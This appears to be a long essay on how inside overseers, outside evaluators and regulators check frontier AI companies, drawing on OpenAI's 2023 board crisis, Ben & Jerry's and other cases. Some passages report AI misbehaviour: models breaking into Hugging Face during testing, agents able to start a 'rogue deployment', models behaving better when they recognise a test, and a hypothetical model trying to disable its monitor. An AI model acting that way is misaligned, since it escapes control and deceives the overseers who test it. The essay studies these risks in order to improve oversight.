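Overseers also need their own lawyer. The outside lawyers who helped OpenAI respond to the July incident worked for the company, as did the technical experts assisting them. A company's lawyer may have good reasons to limit what managers disclose, while a lawyer for the overseers could tell them what they are entitled to see and help them get it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Foundation's board has separate counsel.

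Published minutes would show what members asked and what managers answered, although the body would have to remove details that could help an attacker. A yearly report with a few numbers would be easier to produce, such as the number of briefings, the number of requests for information that managers refused, and the number of days before the overseers learned of each incident. OpenAI's conditions already require the company to report publicly every year on its progress towards its mission, and Anthropic's yearly public benefit report includes a commentary by the Trust. Either company could add these figures without changing its legal structure.

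## What happens when overseers use their power

Well-informed overseers still have to decide whether to act, and they can lose their seats if they do. Two boards with a public mission, Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI's in 2023, openly defied the people who ran or owned their companies, and both lost. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since used smaller powers and apparently met no resistance.

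### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had six members and full control of the company's business. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND.

At noon on 17 November, the other directors dismissed Altman in a video call without Brockman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study by two Harvard legal scholars.

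Investors and senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

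The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. Altman returned, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. According to California Insider, one of Altman's conditions for returning was that the old board be removed.

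Investors had no legal power to override the board. The employees and Microsoft had no vote on its decision either, but together they could have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff.

### What the review and the trial added

Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. But the two are hard to separate, because a board that learns about new products from its chief executive can't oversee their safety if it doesn't believe what he tells it.

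Several witnesses described this problem when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first telling the board, California Insider reported. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified about a memo in which he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley described a toxic culture and doubts about whether the board could oversee the company, Piedmont Exedra reported.

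Some of these witnesses had reasons to be critical. Zilis is Musk's companion, and Murati and Sutskever both left to start competing companies. Altman defended his honesty in court. Even so, people with different interests described much the same problem, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The jury found against Musk on 18 May, but his case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict didn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

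Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profit governance, to suppose that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct. If Altman did this, then on Schizer's view the directors had a good reason to act, but they were poorly prepared for what followed. They had no public explanation that might have persuaded the staff, and the interim chief executive they chose wanted Altman back.

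### Ben & Jerry's and Israel

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the company's social mission and brand. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

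For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says that it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law forbids a business from refusing customers because of where they live, so the company's Israeli licensee could not stop selling there while still selling in Israel. The company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to that promise and said so publicly.

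At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The board can't have caused all of it, because Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time and later failed to buy a business from the drug company GSK.

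In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board's attempt to end those sales had led to this arrangement.

The directors did win some concessions by suing. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select in consultation with the company. It also promised to buy from Palestinian almond growers, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on this for at least ten years. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises, which Unilever denied. An arbitrator had already upheld Unilever's refusal to fund two of the groups Mittal chose.

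Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026, former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. Unless they win, they will have been little safer than Harrow AI's fictional Release Council, which also lost its powers through a bylaw change.

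### Delays that nobody fought over

The SSC, by contrast, met no resistance to its two formal requests for a delay or to the many requests for data that also held up models, according to Zico Kolter's account at the Musk trial. The committee gained its power of delay in September 2024, so it had made the two formal requests in about 20 months. Not For Private Gain found no details of when it made them or why. The delays may have lasted two days or two months, and OpenAI may have improved the models in that time or only supplied a missing document. Managers may have complied because they respect the committee, or because it never asked them to give up much.

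The committee faced a harder decision in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full hacking abilities (Ina Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

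The SSC reportedly cleared Astra. Clearance alone reveals little about the committee's influence. The committee may have insisted on the restrictions, or managers may have proposed them, either on their own initiative or because they expected the committee to insist. An overseer can have a good deal of influence through such expectations without formally objecting, and a list of vetoes would not show it.

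Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, so it isn't evidence of a veto by the committee, even though Paul Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier.

Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. They had no power to order this, so if the report is right, they had some influence through advice alone. The evidence of influence would be stronger if managers had first planned a wide release and then changed their minds.

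Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Even Kolter's brief account came out only because of a lawsuit by one of OpenAI's founders. Once the details of each intervention were no longer sensitive, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the managers' original plan, the overseers' request and what the company then did. Outsiders could then tell whether the overseers had changed the plan or agreed with it.

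### The case for overseers whom investors can remove

Critics usually expect inside overseers to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all want growth. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that overseers may also do too much. They studied what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a public mission.

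The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring success. A company can link a manager's pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of whether AI is benefiting humanity, so it can't reward guardians for serving the mission well. If investors can't remove them either, the guardians answer only to one another, and nobody else can stop them if they pursue a mistaken idea of the mission at great expense or damage the mission through bad judgment.

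Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. They see this at Ben & Jerry's, where the Israeli business became permanent, and at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors. Altman returned, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and Sutskever and Murati left later. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe.

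They found only one other company, Anthropic, that combined such guardians with investors who wanted something different. Patagonia and Bosch have owners with a mission but no outside investors. A trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but both depend on company profits to fund their charitable work, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders.

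Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less likely to have a similar crisis, for three main reasons:

- The Trust's purpose includes shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests on safety and security.
- The Trust elects only a majority of the board. Under the charter in force when they wrote, some decisions could also require either the investors' director or 61% of the board, and four directors out of seven are only 57%.
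- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could end the arrangement. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch".

They think the kill switch matters most. They expect trustees and their directors to avoid anything that would make nearly all investors want to remove them, so investors may never need to use the switch. They also doubt that investors would use it if humanity really were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. Jesse Fried told Gioino that guardians under this threat can push the company in a certain direction "but they can’t go too far".

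Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they advise regulators not to rely on companies to install strong ones. They also don't expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because its directors have changed, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. They worry about the directors of 20 years from now, whom nobody can predict.

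### Why removable overseers may not act

The weakest part of this argument is its confidence about what investors would do in an emergency. When the board has to decide, nobody will know for certain whether a model threatens humanity. The trustees may put the chance of a disaster at 5% while managers put it at 0.1%, and shareholders who would lose billions from a delay have a strong reason to believe the managers. Trustees who expect shareholders to side with the managers may let the model go ahead, and so fail to act in the one situation that justified having a Trust.

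Another explanation for both failures is that the guardians had too little power for what they attempted. Ben & Jerry's directors had a say over the trademark, but Unilever could sell the local rights. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. In each case the mission suffered because the guardians lost. A kill switch would have given investors another way to defeat the guardians, though it might also have discouraged the guardians from starting a fight they couldn't win.

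The harm to OpenAI's mission is also uncertain. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and safety researchers can still do useful work at a new company. If the review was right that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, the episode is weak evidence of what happens when overseers try to make AI safer.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the sample is tiny. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not legally remove, and both had a crisis. Even if only 30% of such companies ever had a crisis, there would be about a 9% chance that both companies in a sample of two had one. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also ran for 21 years before its public failure, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed.

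The method of counting also favours their conclusion. A study of public crises includes guardians who do too much, because they cause lawsuits and headlines, but it would miss those who approve a dangerous product without quarrelling with anyone. According to the paper's disclosure, Jesse Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He was therefore not a complete outsider, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

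Their recommendation, made in May 2026, also needs updating, because the power to override the Trust may since have passed from investors to Anthropic's founders and employees. If it has, a kill switch would do less to protect investors and more to protect managers from the Trust.

### An illustration: veto or delay?

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of removal can change an overseer's choice. Harrow AI's Release Council is reviewing a model that the members expect to cause 100 units of harm, after allowing for what rivals would release anyway. If they keep their jobs, they expect to prevent 80 units of harm from later models. If Harrow overrules the council, the company will release this model as planned and replace the members with people who never object.

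The council can veto the model, which would prevent all 100 units but has a 60% chance of getting the members overruled and replaced. Or it can ask for two more weeks of testing, which would prevent only 30 units but has a 5% chance of the same result.

| Choice | Harm prevented if the decision stands | Chance of being overruled and replaced | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 100 | 60% | 40% of 100, minus 60% of 80 = −8 |
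| Two-week delay | 30 | 5% | 95% of 30, minus 5% of 80 = +24.5 |
| Veto by a better-protected council | 100 | 20% | 80% of 100, minus 20% of 80 = +64 |

With a 60% chance of removal, the veto does more harm than good, even though the council is certain that the model is dangerous. Conscientious members would ask for the delay, and this would not be cowardly, because a doomed veto would also prevent them from doing anything later.

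The veto becomes the better choice only for a much more dangerous model, one with an expected harm above about 380 units if a delay always prevents 30% of the harm and the other numbers stay the same. A council under this threat would therefore briefly delay and then let through many models that it would rather stop.

If better legal protection cut the chance of removal after a veto to 20%, the veto would become worth far more than the delay. However, the same protection would help a council that had misjudged a harmless model and was keeping a useful medical tool from the public. Fried and Reiter worry about this danger. The example doesn't settle how much protection is right, because that depends on how often the council's judgment is better than the company's.

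### The advantage of small powers

Managers have much less reason to fight a two-week delay than the loss of a chief executive. The company loses some revenue and perhaps some pride, but employees are unlikely to resign over it and investors may never hear of it. A delay is also easy to undo, since the model goes on sale two weeks late if the overseers were wrong. This partly answers the complaint that overseers may do too much.

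Regular use can make a power stronger. If a committee asks for more data on every third model, managers will start to schedule time for it. Both sides also find out, while the stakes are fairly low, whether the procedure works. A committee that has never stopped anything may discover during an emergency that the engineers don't know whose approval they need, or that the company's lawyers read the committee's contract differently than it does.

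This could help explain why the SSC's requests went smoothly while the 2023 board's decision nearly destroyed the company. Ben & Jerry's board also seems to have got its way over the Vermont factory by objecting privately. Comparing the SSC with the 2023 board isn't entirely fair, since extra tests can't make a board trust its chief executive. But if the board had regularly delayed releases until it got honest answers, it might have learned sooner whether it could work with him, and it would have had specific examples to show the staff.

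Small powers have two limits. Two more weeks of testing will not make a model safe if nobody knows how to fix it, and overseers who want to stay on good terms with managers may come to ask only for what managers will readily give. Holding a larger power in reserve, such as the SSC's right to halt a release, helps with both problems.

A company's rules could let any two members of a safety committee pause a release once, for 14 days, without giving reasons. A longer halt would need a majority and a written explanation. Before trying to remove a chief executive, the overseers would need a successor who had agreed to stay, evidence they could show to employees, and a plan for telling the company's main partners.

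Anthropic's trustees have few powers between giving advice and replacing directors. They would gain one if their right to demand an outside review of a risk report also paused the release until the reviewers finished, for up to 30 days.

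## How inside overseers compare with outside evaluators and inspectors

The outside reviewers that Anthropic's trustees can bring in cannot delay a model's release. But they can publish their findings and test several companies' models in the same way, which neither the Trust nor OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is in a position to do. How much they achieve depends largely on who grants them access and who can end it.

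### Evaluators who need an invitation

Two of the best-known private evaluators are METR, a non-profit in California, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme (secretly work against their developers). Both test models for the companies that make them. For example, Apollo Research examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026 and compared it with earlier models, according to its *Scheming research*.

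Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026 and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's income, but it can stop cooperating, which would leave METR with much less to evaluate.

Outside evaluators' access varies a good deal between jobs. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it worked mostly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages Anthropic had kept out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In two other exercises, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

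The broadest study was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw written reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

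The companies had no right to approve that report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they still had influence over it. Any of them could have silently left the study before approving the use of its information. They could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons is a real loss, because no trustee or committee member at a single company can make them.

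Publication can still push a company to correct itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR found a subtler problem with the next risk report, one that someone with only the public version could not have caught. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic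 risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Who picks the tester also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluators may be more scrupulous than the Gujarat auditors were, but developers still choose which of them to let in.

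### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies, so taxpayers pay for their tests. The two have tested models jointly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute describes its purpose as giving governments evidence about what frontier models can do.

Both rely on agreements with developers to see a model before its release, usually for a limited time. They publish some results but hold back details that could help an attacker. Neither has the legal power to stop a launch. Their main advantage over METR is that their staff can work with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, which a private tester would rarely see.

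The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must protect trade secrets, which limits what it can publish.

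By December the AI Office had held these powers for only four months, so there was little record to judge. The powers also apply mainly to models on the European market. A model that a company uses only in its own offices in California may fall outside them, even if it is dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the building

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Models can also often recognise a test, so they may behave better during one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, when there was no finished product for an outsider to examine.

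An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access but answers to an outside body. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit a team of embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. In November, he proposed that the law require companies to admit embedded evaluators, as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

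In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work under these terms. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators working with Anthropic. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, says the METR team had six members, with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

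An assessment METR published in November shows how much removals can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

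The terms of that assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

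OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, the same day that *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise.

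The pilot's terms support that criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on site and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but isn't allowed to publish results about it. The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that internal models can be dangerous, but this restriction keeps the public from learning about the models that other testers can't reach.

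Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

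### Whom embedded evaluators answer to

Embedded evaluators answer first to their own organisations, which decide what to investigate within the agreed limits and write the reports. OpenAI also lets Transluce take disputes over access or redactions to its executives and then to the SSC, or directly to the SSC. The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those withheld from the public. This is valuable for a committee with no known staff of its own, but it lasts only as long as the pilot.

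Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

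The point about authority is right, and it also applies to OpenAI's assessors. The point about independence is less clear, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026. But neither disagreement seems to have done Anthropic much harm, and a finding that threatened a launch would be a better test of independence.

Readers can judge an evaluation only if they know the conditions under which it was done. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposed that each report state who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, how it worked, what access and resources the auditor had, how the auditor protected its integrity, and who reviewed the result. METR now opens its reports with a summary of redactions, and Transluce has promised to disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused. A published refusal at least causes the company some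 embarrassment.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in large banks. American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement with clearer rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and must not announce an inspector's arrival to other staff. An inspector who finds a danger reports it to the NRC, which can order the plant to shut down.

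The rules are designed to stop inspectors from growing too loyal to the plant. The NRC hires, pays and promotes them. Operators cover much of the cost through fees, but the fees go to the agency, and operators have no say in which inspectors are assigned. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and they normally leave a plant after at most seven years.

These rules didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors were on site. The audit agency GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented it.

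The NRC's staff had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed that finding. If the inspector general was right, the undue sympathy for the owner was at headquarters, so moving inspectors to another plant every seven years would not have prevented it.

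### Examiners in large banks

Bank examiners have similar protections. They are public employees or work for a Federal Reserve bank, and their agencies rotate them. Since December 2005, senior examiners who leave have also had to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw, because an examiner who hopes to work at a bank has a reason to be lenient with it.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. If capture can happen that quickly, rotating supervisors every few years is much too slow to prevent it.

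Two studies by economists are more encouraging. In 2020, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans than similar banks, without growing more slowly or earning less. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule, and found that the federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often. Since both groups examined the same banks, the difference had to come from the examiners or their agencies.

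Public inspection can therefore reduce risk, but publicly paid inspectors aren't always strict. Neither study tests what happens when an individual examiner stays longer at one bank, so there is still little direct evidence on how often to rotate people. Rotation has a further problem in AI, where there are few specialists and many of them know one another. An evaluator moved from Anthropic to OpenAI may find old friends there too. OpenAI's rules on embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may help more than rotation.

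### The Facebook order

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) negotiated an order with Facebook that combined an inside oversight body with an outside one. The order came with a $5 billion penalty for breaking a 2012 order, under which an outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, had already checked the company's privacy practices every two years. PwC judged Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on a great many of its users.

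The new order, which took effect in 2020 and runs for 20 years, works as follows:

1. Facebook's board sets up a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses them, and removing one takes a supermajority, so Mark Zuckerberg can't do it alone despite holding most of the votes.

2. Compliance officers run the privacy programme. Only the privacy committee can approve or remove them.

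3. An outside assessor tests the programme and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The assessor reports to the privacy committee every quarter.

4. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

5. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers separately certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and face personal penalties for a false statement.

6. Facebook reports any incident that affects the data of 500 or more users to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it.

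This design is much stricter than anything at Anthropic or OpenAI. Each party has a source of information that managers don't control, and the regulator can act if the committee is weak.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully. It said the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom children could contact through its Messenger Kids app, and had given some app developers more access to private data than it admitted. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta rejected the accusations and challenged the FTC's authority in court.

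Some of the alleged problems began before the new committee existed, so they are not all evidence against it. The assessor seems to have worked better than PwC had, probably because it had to do its own testing. The public does not know what the privacy committee did with the assessor's reports. The committee had the power to remove the compliance officers, but the FTC was the one that demanded stronger measures, three years after the order took effect.

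### Which party suits which task

In this table, a contracted evaluator tests a model or a document by agreement with the developer, without working in its offices for long. The description of the public inspector is based on nuclear and banking inspectors, because no AI regulator yet has staff permanently inside a developer.

| | The Trust | The SSC | Contracted evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Public inspector |
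|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The trustees | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The developer, by agreement | The developer, by agreement | A public agency |
| What they see | Briefings and what they request | Briefings and what they request | One model or report, often for a few weeks | Internal systems and staff, for weeks or longer | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| May they publish | Yearly commentary | No regular reports known | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions | Through the agency, within legal limits |
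| Can they stop a release | Only through directors | Yes | No | No | The agency can, if the law allows |
| Can they replace managers | Through directors | No | No | No | Bank regulators can in serious cases |
| Can they compare companies | No | No | Yes, if companies agree | Yes, if placed at several | Yes |
| Who can end their role | Holders of the override | The Foundation's board, with California's agreement | The developer | The developer | Lawmakers |

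Suppose an evaluator embedded at Harrow AI, the fictional company with a Release Council, discovers three days before a launch that the company's monitoring system misses one in five attempts by a model to disable it. The evaluator previously tested a rival's system, which missed only one in 20. Harrow's managers reply that no monitor is perfect and that the launch is in three days.

Harrow's Release Council would probably never have found the flaw. Three scientists reading reports don't have weeks to spend attacking a monitoring system, and without access to the rival's results, they couldn't tell whether one in five was normal. The evaluator can measure the flaw and make the comparison, but cannot delay Friday's launch. A published report might take a month, and Harrow could remove the figures from it. If the evaluator phones the council, the council can halt the release that afternoon.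 If managers keep ignoring such warnings, only the directors can replace them, a power no evaluator should have.

As long as developers choose their evaluators, letting evaluators halt a release would give developers a strong reason to choose lenient ones. It would also let a private organisation that nobody elected decide which products the public may use. Evaluators might find it harder to get information too, since employees talk less freely to someone who can cancel their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) doesn't ask for a veto, but warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

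Inside bodies are poorly placed to publish reports on the company themselves. Trustees and directors need managers to speak openly to them, and publishing could discourage that. Directors also have duties to the company that make public criticism awkward. And any report they wrote on a dangerous release would partly be an assessment of their own failure to stop it.

A public inspector is most useful where a company might refuse access. Harrow could end the evaluator's contract after an embarrassing report, as any developer can today, but it couldn't expel a government inspector. An agency could also order the same test at every company and publish the results side by side. Unlike METR, it wouldn't have to worry about offending companies it depends on. It would need people who understand frontier models, and the government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

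The links between these parties need as much care as their separate powers. An evaluator has to know whom to warn, and that may not be obvious at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Anthropic's safety framework gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the managers whose judgment the evaluator may be questioning. Anthropic could let embedded evaluators take urgent findings to the directors on its safety and risk committee, with a copy to the trustees.

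OpenAI has made a start by sending Transluce's full findings to the SSC, but its managers still approve the team and decide what it may see. The Facebook order gave a regulator the corresponding power over the assessor. As a smaller step, OpenAI could let the SSC choose the evaluators, rule on their requests for access and decide when to end their contracts. Managers could still raise security concerns, but they would need the committee's agreement to keep an evaluator out.

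## Do inside bodies support regulation or take its place?

The Federal Trade Commission's Facebook order made a company's own privacy committee serve a public purpose. Legislators could do something similar with safety committees at AI companies. But a company with a respected committee might persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary.

If inside bodies support regulation, we would expect legislators to write laws that rely on them, officials to use their records, and companies that ignore their own overseers to get into legal trouble. If inside bodies displace regulation, we would expect laws to come later or require less where companies have visible overseers, and someone to cite those overseers as the reason. Both could happen together, because a law might rely on a company's committee and be weaker as a result.

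### Making a company police itself

Braithwaite (1982), an Australian criminologist, worked out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* how a government could use a company's own inspectors. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives and thought company inspectors were often better than public ones. At one American drug company's Australian factory, headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, announced in advance. Company inspectors could also set traps. One manager slipped weak samples of a drug into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal authority to do.

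However, good inspectors don't make a company willing to act on what they find. Managers will usually fix a problem if it costs them little, and commonly ignore advice that would cost more. Braithwaite's remedy had six parts:

1. Each company writes safety rules to suit its own circumstances.

2. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.

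3. The company sets up an independent group of inspectors to enforce the rules.

4. Government inspectors check that this group is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many offenders the company has disciplined.

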